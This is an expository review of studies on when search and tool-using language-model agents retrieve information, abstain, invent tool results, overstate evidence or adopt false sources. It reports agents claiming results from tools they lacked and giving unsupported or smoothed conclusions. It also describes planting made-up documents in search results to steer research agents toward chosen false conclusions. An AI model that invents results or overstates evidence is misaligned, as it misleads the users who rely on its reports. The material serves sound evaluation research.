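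Models remembered little about unpopular subjects, and larger models were hardly better. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, one with 20 billion got 16%, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 got 19%. A model with only 2.7 billion parameters beat text-davinci-003 on these questions when it could read a retrieved Wikipedia paragraph. This fits the theory that models can't reliably learn arbitrary facts that rarely appear in their training text. (Current models recall far more than these did, so the percentages are out of date.)

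The table shows how text-davinci-003 did on all of PopQA with and without one retrieved paragraph, as shares of all questions.

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval corrected 17% of the answers and changed another 10% from right to wrong. In the latter cases, the retrieved paragraph contained the right answer only 14% of the time, so the usual cause was a bad search result. Choosing the better source for every question would get 51% right, compared with 34% from memory alone and 41% from always retrieving. Both sources give wrong answers to the remaining 49%, where the agent would need a better search or should abstain.

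Mallen and colleagues then tested a simple rule, adaptive retrieval. The system retrieves a paragraph only if the subject's popularity is below a threshold, which they set separately for each type of question. The best version, which combined retrieval with passages the model wrote from memory, reached 46.5%, 5.3 points more than any method that treated every question the same way.

The rule doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so overconfidence can't prevent a search. But popularity only roughly predicts whether a model will answer correctly, with a correlation of about 0.4 for text-davinci-003 and lower for smaller models. The rule also fails on popular myths. If a model has learned a falsehood about a famous person, the system will rely on the model's memory instead of searching, because the person is popular.

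### Learning from people and from text

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to search by imitating people. It recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people using a text-based browser to answer questions, most of them from a Reddit forum. GPT-3 learned to issue the same commands: search, click, scroll, quote a passage and stop. People then compared pairs of the model's answers, and a second model learned to predict which answer they would prefer. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted preference. People preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time.

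WebGPT had to quote at least one source before it could write an answer, so it had to decide what to search for and when it had read enough, but not whether to search. Nakano and colleagues warn that GPT-3's biases influence these choices and that WebGPT usually accepts the assumptions in a question. They did not measure how much of this came from GPT-3, but one of their examples shows the danger. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success, GPT-3 replied that it had no comment, while WebGPT found an unreliable source and answered that wishes can come true "by the power of thought".

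WebGPT was more truthful overall than GPT-3 on the same test of common misconceptions, so this example was not typical. But WebGPT almost always tried to answer, while GPT-3 declined to answer 49% of the questions when its prompt encouraged caution. Training on human preferences had made WebGPT better at finding evidence without teaching it to abstain when the evidence was poor.

Toolformer replaced human judgment with a test of whether a tool's result helps predict the next words of a text. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, insert possible tool calls into ordinary web text. The tools were a question-answering system, Wikipedia search, a calculator, a translator and a calendar. A program ran each call and then computed the model's loss on the words after position $i$, where the call appeared:

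$$L_i(\mathbf{z}) = -\sum_{j \ge i} w_{j-i}\,\log p(x_j \mid \mathbf{z}, x_{1:j-1}).$$

Here $x_j$ is the $j$th token of the text and $\mathbf{z}$ is what the model sees in front of the text. The weights $w$ are positive only for the first five tokens after the call, and the first token has a weight of $1/3$. The program kept a call if

$$\min\big(L_i(\text{no call}),\; L_i(\text{call without its result})\big) - L_i(\text{call with its result}) \ge \tau,$$

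where $\tau$ is a threshold set for each tool. The model then trained on the text with these calls included.

If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 1% on its own and 80% after reading the tool's result, the improvement on that token alone lowers the loss by $\frac{1}{3}\ln(0.80/0.01) = 1.46$. In one real case, a sentence gave the length of the Nile as 6,853 kilometres, and a tool call that returned this number lowered the loss by 2.08. In another, the calculator divided 85 patients by 23 (from "23%") just before the text gave an unrelated percentage. The result didn't help, and the loss rose by 0.02.

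This filter handles a model's confident errors well when the text is true. If the model assigns a high probability to the wrong number, its loss without the call is high, so the program keeps the call. But the filter tests only agreement with the text. If a web page repeats a myth and the tool returns the correct fact, the result may make the next words harder to predict, and the program would then discard a call that could have corrected the model.

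Toolformer learned, to some extent, to call a tool when it needed one. On T-REx, a test of short factual statements, it called a tool for 40.3% of examples under ordinary decoding. Without tools, it would have scored about 21% on those examples, compared with 44.3% on the examples where it did not call one. Using tools raised its score on the harder examples to 53%.

The best version made almost no choice about when to call a tool, because it called one for nearly every example. For the main experiments, Schick and colleagues let the model start a call whenever the marker for one was among its ten most likely next tokens. The share of examples with a call rose to 98.1%, and the overall score rose from 47.8% to 53.5%. The test had no penalty for calls, so searching nearly every time was a good policy. Schick and colleagues list the missing penalty as a limitation.

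### Rewarding only the final answer

Toolformer could make only one call per example and could not refine a poor search. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train agents that could search repeatedly. The base models were the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A short prompt instructed the model to reason, to search if it lacked knowledge, and to answer when it needed nothing more. The outcome reward was 1 if the final answer exactly matched the reference and 0 otherwise. Training made the choices in successful trajectories more likely, and nobody had to write demonstrations.

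These trajectories contain text that the model didn't write, because each search adds three Wikipedia passages. If a trajectory has 150 tokens from the model and 450 from Wikipedia, an ordinary training step would draw three quarters of its signal from the passages. The model would learn to produce text that resembles search results, which is not its job and could even encourage it to invent them. Search-R1 therefore masks the retrieved tokens. Leaving out terms that limit how far the model can change, the objective is

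$$J = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,\rho_t A_t}{\sum_t I_t},$$

where $I_t$ is 1 for a token the model wrote and 0 for a retrieved one. $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one, and $A_t$ measures how much better the trajectory went than expected. The model still reads the passages, but training doesn't push it to reproduce them.

The 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 43.1% across seven question sets with masking and 34.3% without it, and it did worse on every set without masking. The same base model scored 27.6% after reinforcement learning with no search. *R-Search* (2025) also masks retrieved documents, for similar reasons, but trains on the evidence that the model extracts from them in its own words, to improve how the model uses sources.

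Masking probably also limits how much training corrects the model's memory. The agent learns to look things up but isn't directly trained on the facts it finds, so it may keep its factual errors and repeat them when it answers without searching.

### Needless searches and missing ones

An outcome reward gives a right answer the same score after ten searches as after none. Jin and colleagues found that their agent searched more as training went on. *SAAS* (2026) reports that an agent trained with such a reward quickly began to search by default, even when it could answer without searching, and kept searching after it had found enough evidence.

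In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) report that needless tool calls can lower accuracy as well as raise costs. They gave models school maths problems and classed a problem as easy if the model solved it without tools in at least four of eight attempts. With tools, Gemini 3's accuracy on easy problems fell from 98.0% to 86.5%.

Part of that fall may come from how the problems were grouped. A model solves some problems by luck, and those end up in the easy group, so its score there would tend to drop in any second round. GPT-5.2, for example, made only 0.10 tool calls per easy problem, yet its score fell by 4.3 points. For tool calls to explain the whole drop, more than 40% of them would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

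A second analysis is more reliable because it used 1,024 attempts per problem to estimate what each model could do without tools. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without them. On problems it solved less than 20% of the time, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call. Zeng and colleagues think the models wrongly believed they had already found the answer. For an agent with false beliefs, these missing calls are a more serious failure than unnecessary ones.

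*Search Wisely* (2025) found the same failure on factual questions. It examined R1-Searcher, another agent trained by reinforcement learning. On questions where the agent made no searches, more than 72% of its steps contained errors. The agent's decision to skip a search was therefore a poor sign that it knew the answer.

Missing searches seem to account for a smaller share of failures in agents built for long research tasks. *SearchAuditor* (2026) attributes 22.8% of such agents' failures to never finding the decisive evidence. The share was 29–33% for agents that searched little and 16–19% for those that searched a lot. In the other failures, the agents mishandled evidence or candidate answers.

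Models may have better information about their need for tools than their behaviour suggests. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on tasks that ranged from trivial to nearly impossible without a tool. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models that tools were expensive reduced both needless and necessary calls. Qwen3-4B lost about 2.5 times as much accuracy per call avoided on hard tasks as on easy ones.

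Sun and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal activations just before it replied, whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier rated the first as more likely to fail 89% to 96% of the time. Based on its prediction, they started the model's reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question". This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%.

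This is encouraging, but the test provides little evidence about confident false beliefs. Its hard factual questions concern invented people and events, which the model has never read about. A classifier could learn to detect unfamiliar names and still miss a familiar myth. To check this, researchers would need to test it on questions where a model reliably gives the same wrong answer.

### Requests for tools that do not exist

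An agent also makes a mistake when it decides to use a tool that isn't available. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether training models to reason makes them more likely to invent tools or misuse irrelevant ones. They selected 296 tools and had ChatGPT draft two requests for each, then had people check that the requests couldn't be answered from memory alone.

In the no-tool test, the user names a tool that the model doesn't have. One request is to use `get_restaurant_address` to find the Blue Elephant Restaurant. Qwen2.5-7B's response was that it had used the tool and that the address was "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". In the distractor test, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator when the user asks about the weather. The right response in both tests is that the necessary tool is missing.

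Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the replies. It counted a reply as a hallucination if the tested model claimed to have the missing tool, answered directly or tried to create a replacement. The last category is broad, since a model that offers to write a small program may not have said anything false. Yin and colleagues checked some of the verdicts by hand and agreed with most of them.

Their central experiment compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, with the same reinforcement learning method, data and reward. In direct training, the model called tools without writing any reasoning first, while in think-then-act training it had to reason before each call. The reward column shows how well each version did on the tool tasks it was trained on.

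| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, distractor | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Direct training | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Think-then-act training | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The rise from direct training is small, and chance could explain the 6.6 points in the no-tool test. The rise from think-then-act training is far too large to be chance. A general loss of ability doesn't explain it either, since scores on two instruction-following tests fell by less than three points and the score on a separate tool-calling test rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

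Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase in hallucination is associated more with the reasoning step than with reinforcement learning in general. The comparison is good, but it leaves another explanation open because the think-then-act model also learned much more from its training, as its higher reward shows. If hallucination rose in proportion to reward, a model with a reward of 0.28 would have a rate of about 49% in the no-tool test. Direct training produced 41.4%, not far below that. Comparing the two methods at the same reward would show how much of the increase comes from the reasoning itself.

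The training tasks may matter too. Each one supplied the tools needed to solve it, so declining was never right. The model could reasonably have learned that a request for a tool always means one is available.

To test whether exposure to tool tasks was necessary for hallucination to increase, Yin and colleagues trained the same base model only on school maths problems, without tools. Its maths accuracy rose steadily, and so did its hallucination rate in both tests. Bad habits learned from tool tasks therefore can't fully explain the increase. However, this run had no matching version without reasoning, so it can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning.

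They also examined the models' internal activations to find out why hallucination increases. After the maths training, activations had changed much more for tool requests than for maths problems, which suggested that the training had damaged tool use as a side effect. But after the tool training, activations changed by similar amounts for both kinds of input, so the activations don't yet explain the increase.

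In these tests, the model inherits a tendency to go along with a request, since no training text could have taught it the address of an imaginary restaurant on Delicious Street. The effect on an agent is similar to that of an inherited factual error. The agent reports a result it never obtained, and the false result becomes part of its context.

### Reasoning in larger and newer models

Yin and colleagues ran the same tests on other open models, comparing a standard version of each with a version that reasons at length.

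| Model | No tool, standard | No tool, reasoning | Distractor, standard | Distractor, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 74.3% | 54.7% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.7% | 6.1% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek (671B) | 10.8% | 17.6% | 33.8% | 42.6% |
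| Kimi K2 (1T) | 1.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 21.3% |

The reasoning version did worse every time, which is good evidence of a real effect in these models. But most of the increases are far smaller than in the main experiment. For Kimi K2, the largest model, the no-tool rate rose from about 3 requests in 296 to about 13. Differences between model generations are also larger than most differences between the reasoning and non-reasoning versions. For example, Qwen3-8B with reasoning invented tools far less often than the older Qwen2.5-7B did without it. The 90.2% figure therefore describes a small model after one kind of training, and it would be a mistake to expect a similar rate from a current frontier model.

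Only Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B have a reasoning mode that users can switch on and off, so their weights are the same with and without reasoning. In the other pairs, the reasoning version was also trained differently, so the comparison is weaker evidence about reasoning itself.

Evidence also suggests that reasoning lowers error rates in frontier models. In the chess test in *HalluWorld*, reasoning before answering removed all of GPT-5.5's errors. *HalluHard* links effective reasoning to fewer hallucinations in strong models.

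These results are compatible if the effect of reasoning depends on whether the model has the information it needs. The list of chess moves contained everything needed to answer, and reasoning let the model work through it. In the no-tool test, reasoning can't produce the restaurant's address, and longer reasoning gives the model more chances to wrongly conclude that it has the address. GPT-5.5's results in the Linux terminal fit this account, since even with reasoning its main weakness was answering questions that the record couldn't settle.

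Instructions to reason about tools can also fail because the model doesn't make the call it plans. When Sun and colleagues told models to consider whether they needed a tool before acting, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy dropped from 83.1% to 47.9%. The model often wrote that it would call a tool and then never produced a valid call.

### Training agents to search less or abstain

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of being right from memory and 90% after a search. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, abstaining earns 0 and each search deducts 0.1. Answering from memory scores an average of $0.5 - 1.5 = -1$, and searching first scores $0.9 - 0.3 - 0.1 = 0.5$, so the agent should search. If it has no search tool, it should abstain. Search-R1's reward, like most benchmarks, gives 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so under that reward an agent without a working tool should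 always guess.

Several groups penalize needless tool calls. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) has a small model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each call was necessary and subtracts from the agent's reward if it wasn't. The judge assesses whether a competent model would need the tool, without testing the agent's own knowledge. If the agent is wrong about something that most models get right, the penalty could discourage the search that would correct the error.

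*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) avoids this by testing the agent itself. The agent attempts each question with and without tools. If it succeeds without them, it trains on an attempt with no tool calls. If it succeeds only with tools, it trains on the correct attempt with the fewest calls. If the agent holds a false belief, it answers wrongly without tools, so the method still trains it to search. However, a lucky guess can still be treated as knowledge.

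This kind of training can greatly reduce tool calls. Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to prefer correct answers with few calls. It made 82.8% fewer calls, and its accuracy rose by 3%. In a separate experiment, they changed the reward in reinforcement learning to balance correctness against tool use. Calls fell by 66.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% for a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy. The experiments used maths problems, which a model can often solve without a tool. Training a model to make fewer calls would be riskier for questions about obscure facts.

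Asking an agent whether it has enough information to answer is a weaker safeguard. *MetaRAG* (2026) does this during a task, but an agent with a confident false belief will say yes. The method also uses a second model to look for answers given too early. That model can catch the error because it is given the correct answer, which is available in training but not in ordinary use.

Training agents to abstain has had a clearer downside. Yin and colleagues first instructed their think-then-act model not to use tools that hadn't been provided, but this lowered the no-tool hallucination rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. They then used pairs of responses to train the model to prefer admitting that a necessary tool was missing over inventing a result. To keep it from learning to refuse everything, they included pairs in which the tool was available and the better response was to use it rather than refuse.

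This training lowered the no-tool rate to 55.8% and the distractor rate to 71.4%, but the task reward fell from 0.45 to 0.34. The model lost almost half of the reward it had gained from learning to use tools, and it still invented tools more often than it did before tool-use training. If hallucination and reward rise together linearly, this result is only slightly better than undoing half of the tool-use training.

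Yin and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, which is too strong a conclusion from one small model and two remedies. They did not try rewarding abstention during reinforcement learning or including tasks with missing tools from the start. Training can improve an agent's judgment, as the calibration reward in *Closing the Reflection Gap* did. A model can also become more cautious without losing accuracy, as GPT-6 Astra's results on AA-Omniscience show. But that test allows no tools, so it doesn't measure whether Astra searches when it should.

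## How agents read the evidence they retrieve

An agent can find the right page and still write a false sentence. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of agents that write investment research, describes one agent that reported that the UK's competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon's marketplace in February 2024. The agent cited the regulator's own page on the case, which gives the closing date as 3 November. Across the test, 10–20% of claims had no verifiable support in the sources they cited.

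### From search result to cited sentence

The wrong date could have entered at any of several steps, starting with the agent's query. If the agent already believed that the case ended in 2024, it may have searched for news from that year. A false detail in the user's question can also lead to a wrong answer. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a newsletter's account of tests that asked six models about BBC news stories in February 2026, notes that a mistaken name in a question makes a correct answer less likely.

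Research agents usually have two tools for retrieving text, according to *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026). A search returns the title, address and a short snippet of each result, while a fetch returns the whole page. An agent that never fetches the page may never see the date. Agents often seem to skip the fetch. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined 65 reports from each of two models and checked which of the cited documents the model had opened while writing. GPT-5.6 Luna had opened 19% of 496 documents, and Claude Sonnet 5 had opened 2% of 1,458. For the rest, Luna relied on snippets with a median length of 585 characters, or roughly 100 words.

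Next, the agent selected a passage and put it into its own words. A case timetable may list several dates, and the agent can easily copy the wrong one. The model's parametric knowledge can also influence the date it writes, even when the page is in its context. Finally, the agent attached a citation, which can be wrong even if the sentence is true. Another report in the same benchmark correctly stated that Synopsys bought Ansys for $35 billion, but cited a web address that seems never to have existed.

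A reader who has only the report and the cited page can't tell which step produced "February 2024". In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) located such errors in three open-source research systems by comparing each step's output with its own input, so a sentence that accurately repeats a false note counts as correct at the step that wrote it. The table gives the percentage of sampled sentences or excerpts with a mistake, including unsupported statements and missing or incomplete citations.

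| Step | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpt from one document | 3.8 | 6.4 | |
| Summary of one document | | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Summary of all results for a query | 62.0 | | |
| Research notes | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Chapter drafts | | 61.6 | |
| Final report | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Models made few mistakes when they handled one document at a time and many when they combined several. A difference in model quality can't explain this in MS-Agent, because its one-document summaries came from GPT-5 nano, the weakest model in that system. But the model does matter. TrajectoryKit used a small open model for every step and made far more mistakes on the same kind of summary, and its final reports often attached an invented statistic to a real source. (The judge, GPT-5 mini, matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences, so only the large differences are reliable.)

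### When memory and the page disagree

If a model already knows that Apple designed its remote for Front Row, a correct answer doesn't show whether it used the retrieved article or its memory. Researchers can find out by editing the article, for example by replacing "Front Row" with "QuickTime", and then asking which program the remote was for. A model that answers "QuickTime" used the article, while one that answers "Front Row" used its parametric knowledge. Swapping one name for another in this way is called entity substitution. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) lists IfQA and DisentQA, both from 2023, among the tests that use edited evidence.

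The results of such tests depend on what counts as success. ConFiQA, a later test of this kind, gives credit for the edited answer, as *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) explains. A model that accepts everything it reads would therefore get a perfect score. Other researchers treat the same behaviour as a failure. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites ClashEval, a 2024 study by Wu, Wu and Zou, as part of the evidence that false passages can override what models know.

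Neither habit is right in general. Suppose that memory is right with probability $m$ and the source with probability $s$, that their errors are independent, and that exactly one of them is right about a particular fact. The odds in favour of the source are

$$\frac{s(1-m)}{m(1-s)}.$$

If a source that is 95% reliable contradicts a model's memory that is 60% reliable, the odds are $0.38/0.03$, or about 13 to 1, in favor of the source. But if the model overestimates its memory's reliability at 99%, the calculation gives $0.0095/0.0495$, or about 5 to 1 in favor of memory. Overconfidence can therefore cause an agent to reject a correction, and can also keep it from running the search that would have found one.

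Models seem to rely on memory for well-known facts and on retrieved text when they are less confident, according to evidence reviewed in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). This is sensible for most facts, but not for popular myths. A model can also follow a passage without noticing that it conflicts with the model's memory. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) distinguishes this compliance from resolution, in which the model detects the conflict and decides between the two answers. Both can produce the same answer, so testing a model with edited passages isn't enough to show which occurred.

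Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, extended this work to agents with search tools. They first had each base model answer questions from three demanding benchmarks closed-book and check its own answers. They then selected questions on which the model was confident and wrong, and compared them with questions on which it was confident and right or had no strong belief. The table gives the agents' scores out of 100 after they used their tools.

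| Agent | MoNaCo, false belief | MoNaCo, comparison | BrowseComp, false belief | BrowseComp, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 30.1 | 50.2 | 29.4 | 28.3 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3 | 14.0 | 55.2 | 44.0 |
| Qwen-Agent with Qwen3.5-9B | 26.9 | 42.4 | 14.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen-Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 34.1 | 40.0 | 6.7 | 1.1 |

If agents inherit false beliefs from their base models, they should do worse on questions where the base model holds one. On MoNaCo they did, and for the first three agents the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On BrowseComp, both Qwen agents did significantly better on such questions, probably because the two groups contain different questions. Answers to BrowseComp questions are hard to find, and a question may be easier if it brings a plausible answer to mind, even a wrong one. The comparison group also combines questions where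 the model's belief was correct with questions where it had no belief, so neither result isolates the effect of inheritance.

The trajectories provide more direct evidence that agents can see the right answer and not use it. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, mentions of the correct answer were concentrated in the first tenth of the trajectory. Some of these mentions may have been passing references or entries in lists of candidates, so they don't prove that the agent recognised the answer.

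The agents also rarely expressed doubt to the user. On MoNaCo, OpenHands with GPT-5 acknowledged uncertainty in 1.6% of its wrong answers. When Sun and colleagues added an instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts, the share rose to 60.7%, but the agent's score fell from 30.1 to 23.2.

In a simpler experiment, the researchers supplied two contradictory passages with each question. OpenHands scored 3.2%, compared with 58.4% when both passages were correct. The drop is surprisingly large, since choosing at random between a true and a false passage would give about 50%. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which matched answer text and could mark a reply wrong for presenting both versions.

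### Accepting a false source

Zhu and colleagues tested the opposite failure, in which an agent starts without a false belief and adopts one from a document. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had a model write documents supporting it. They inserted these documents into the agents' search results and measured how often the final report endorsed the conclusion, not counting reports that only mentioned or refuted it.

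One experiment tested whether false documents could lead research agents to a chosen conclusion. It used two open research frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three base models. No report reached the chosen conclusion without the false documents, but an average of 54.7% did with one. Adding more made little difference, and the rate with five was 58.3%. These figures don't show how often agents are misled on the ordinary web, where false documents written for the exact question being researched are presumably much rarer.

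The agents' base models could recognise the same documents as false when asked to check them. The researchers had five models with search tools, including all three base models, check each document separately, and kept only those that all five rejected. A fact-checking request tells the model to look for falsehoods, but a research agent has to decide to do so while it also plans, takes notes and writes.

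How documents were presented affected the agents more than it should have. With three documents per task, 61.0% of reports adopted the false conclusion if the documents looked like academic papers, compared with 37.5% if they looked like social media posts. Attributing the documents to a less authoritative institution lowered the rate from 61.0% to 46.2%. Their position in the search results had little effect.

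Timing had the largest effect on whether agents adopted false claims. The adoption rate was 40.5% when the false material was present from the start and 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that meets a false claim early may later find better evidence or drop the claim from its notes, but it has to judge a late one on the spot. Instructing agents to corroborate important claims reduced adoption in DeerFlow from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model.

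These false conclusions came from the documents, since no report reached them without those documents. The agents may have inherited a readiness to believe text that looks credible. The framework also affected how often reports adopted the false conclusion. With the weakest base model, 76% of DeerFlow's reports did so, compared with 55% of WebThinker's. DeerFlow passes documents to its report writer fairly directly, while WebThinker compresses them first, which may have removed some false claims.

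### The same models with and without search

*HalluHard*, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, measured how much search helps when a model has to support what it writes. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. Except in coding, the tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim, from memory if it has no search tool.

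The judge, based on GPT-5 mini, extracts claims from the answers and searches for each cited source. It can read full documents, including PDFs, and searches up to five times per claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as described or doesn't fully support what the model wrote. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 questions from each of the first three domains and judged up to five claims per answer, giving at most 1,500 claims per domain.

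Two postgraduate students checked the judge on more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of verdicts about whether the source existed and 92.5% of verdicts about whether it supported the claim. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of verdicts about existence and 87.9% of verdicts about support. An older judge that reads only search snippets matched 81.8% on support. The newer judge still disagreed with the students on about one support verdict in eight, and ten answers from one domain are weak evidence that it is reliable on law or medicine.

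For coding, the judge instead checked each response for invented packages, imports and functions, and marked the whole response as a hallucination if it found any. The table shows the percentage of claims that the judge marked as hallucinations or, for coding, the percentage of responses.

| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
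|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average error rate for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The rate rose only for GPT-5.2 on legal cases, by 2.1 points, and for Opus on coding, by 3.3 points. Both rises are small enough to be chance, so it is safer to conclude that search gave no measurable benefit there. Both models now have successors, so these error rates are probably out of date.

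The results for research questions separate two kinds of failure.

| Model | Source missing or wrong (%) | Content unsupported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4 | 51.6 |

Search eliminated most citations of nonexistent sources but left many claims that the cited source doesn't support. With search, about three quarters of the hallucinated claims from Opus and nearly nine tenths of those from GPT-5.2 cited a real source. These errors are harder to notice because the link works and the paper is on the right subject.

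Part of the reason is that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, while the judge could. A model might have seen only a paper's title and abstract, then guessed its methods or described them from memory. Fan and colleagues also observed that Claude cited more encyclopaedia articles and GPT more research papers, which probably explains some of the gap between them. Opus may have done better partly because it cited sources it could read.

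Because the benchmark tests grounding, it counts a true fact attributed to the wrong paper as a hallucination. Some of the fall in the hallucination rate, from 60.0% without search to 30.2% with it, must come from better citations for facts the model could already state correctly. The comparison shows how often search helps a model support its claims, but it can't show how many factual errors search corrected.

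Without search, stronger models generally had lower error rates. The average fell from 85.1% for GPT-5 nano to 71.8% for GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2, all with reasoning off or at its minimum. Reasoning before answering often lowered the rate too, but more reasoning didn't always lower it further. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. At higher effort, both models wrote longer answers with more sources and more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

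Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in the domains that required citations. For research questions, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own earlier mistakes. But repeated references account for only some of the later errors, and follow-up questions may also ask for more obscure details. In coding, the rate fell, apparently because conversations that began with a broad request narrowed to fixing one function.

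A separate experiment tested models on obscure items and invented ones, using short questions that didn't require citations. One was about the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar. Another was about which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, a work that doesn't exist. Models abstained more often on the invented items and gave more false answers about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that obscure items appear occasionally in the training text, so the model recognises the name and has some chance of guessing the details correctly.

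Tests that use invented people and events, like the one for predicting when a model needs a tool, may make agents look better than they are. Reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain much more often, especially on obscure items, but made DeepSeek's model abstain less often.

### How much the writing procedure contributes

A sentence can also misrepresent its sources without containing an invented fact. Singha Roy and colleagues use the term "smoothing" for conclusions stronger or broader than the evidence behind them. For example, one agent wrote that a method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of training a shared model on dissimilar data from different institutions while strictly preserving privacy. According to the evidence, the method reduces both problems, but performance still declines as the data become more dissimilar, and attacks on privacy remain possible.

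Checking each citation separately can miss this, because the cited paper does support part of the claim. The researchers therefore had one model search all the cited documents for supporting evidence and another for limits and counterevidence. A judge then compared each conclusion with all the evidence they found and scored it from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). Keeping the exact wording matters in such tests. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), which examines hallucination over whole research trajectories, instructs the model that splits reports into claims never to separate a claim from its conditions.

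On a set of questions about AI research, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or higher, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The true shares may be lower, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores in that range. Smoothing was worse for some types of question. When a user asks which of two methods is more promising, the agent may choose one and omit the conditions under which the other is better.

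The same models wrote the reports again under different conditions, to test how much of this came from the procedure. In some versions, the models couldn't search but received the full text of the documents they had previously cited. In others, they were told to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The table gives the percentage of conclusions that scored 3 or higher.

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
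|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29 | 61 |
| Web search with instructions | 26 | 44 |
| Full documents | 23 | 51 |
| Full documents with instructions | 12 | 25 |

Full documents and instructions together cut the share by more than half for both models. Either one alone helped much less, perhaps because an agent can't report a limitation it hasn't read and may leave out one it has read unless told to include it. The new reports were longer and had only slightly fewer conclusions, so the models didn't improve simply by saying less.

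The models' weights were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that more than half of the serious overstatement on these questions depended on how the agent read and wrote. The base model still contributes, since Sonnet's share was twice Luna's even with full documents and instructions. But each model worked from its own set of documents, so differences between the documents may explain part of that gap.

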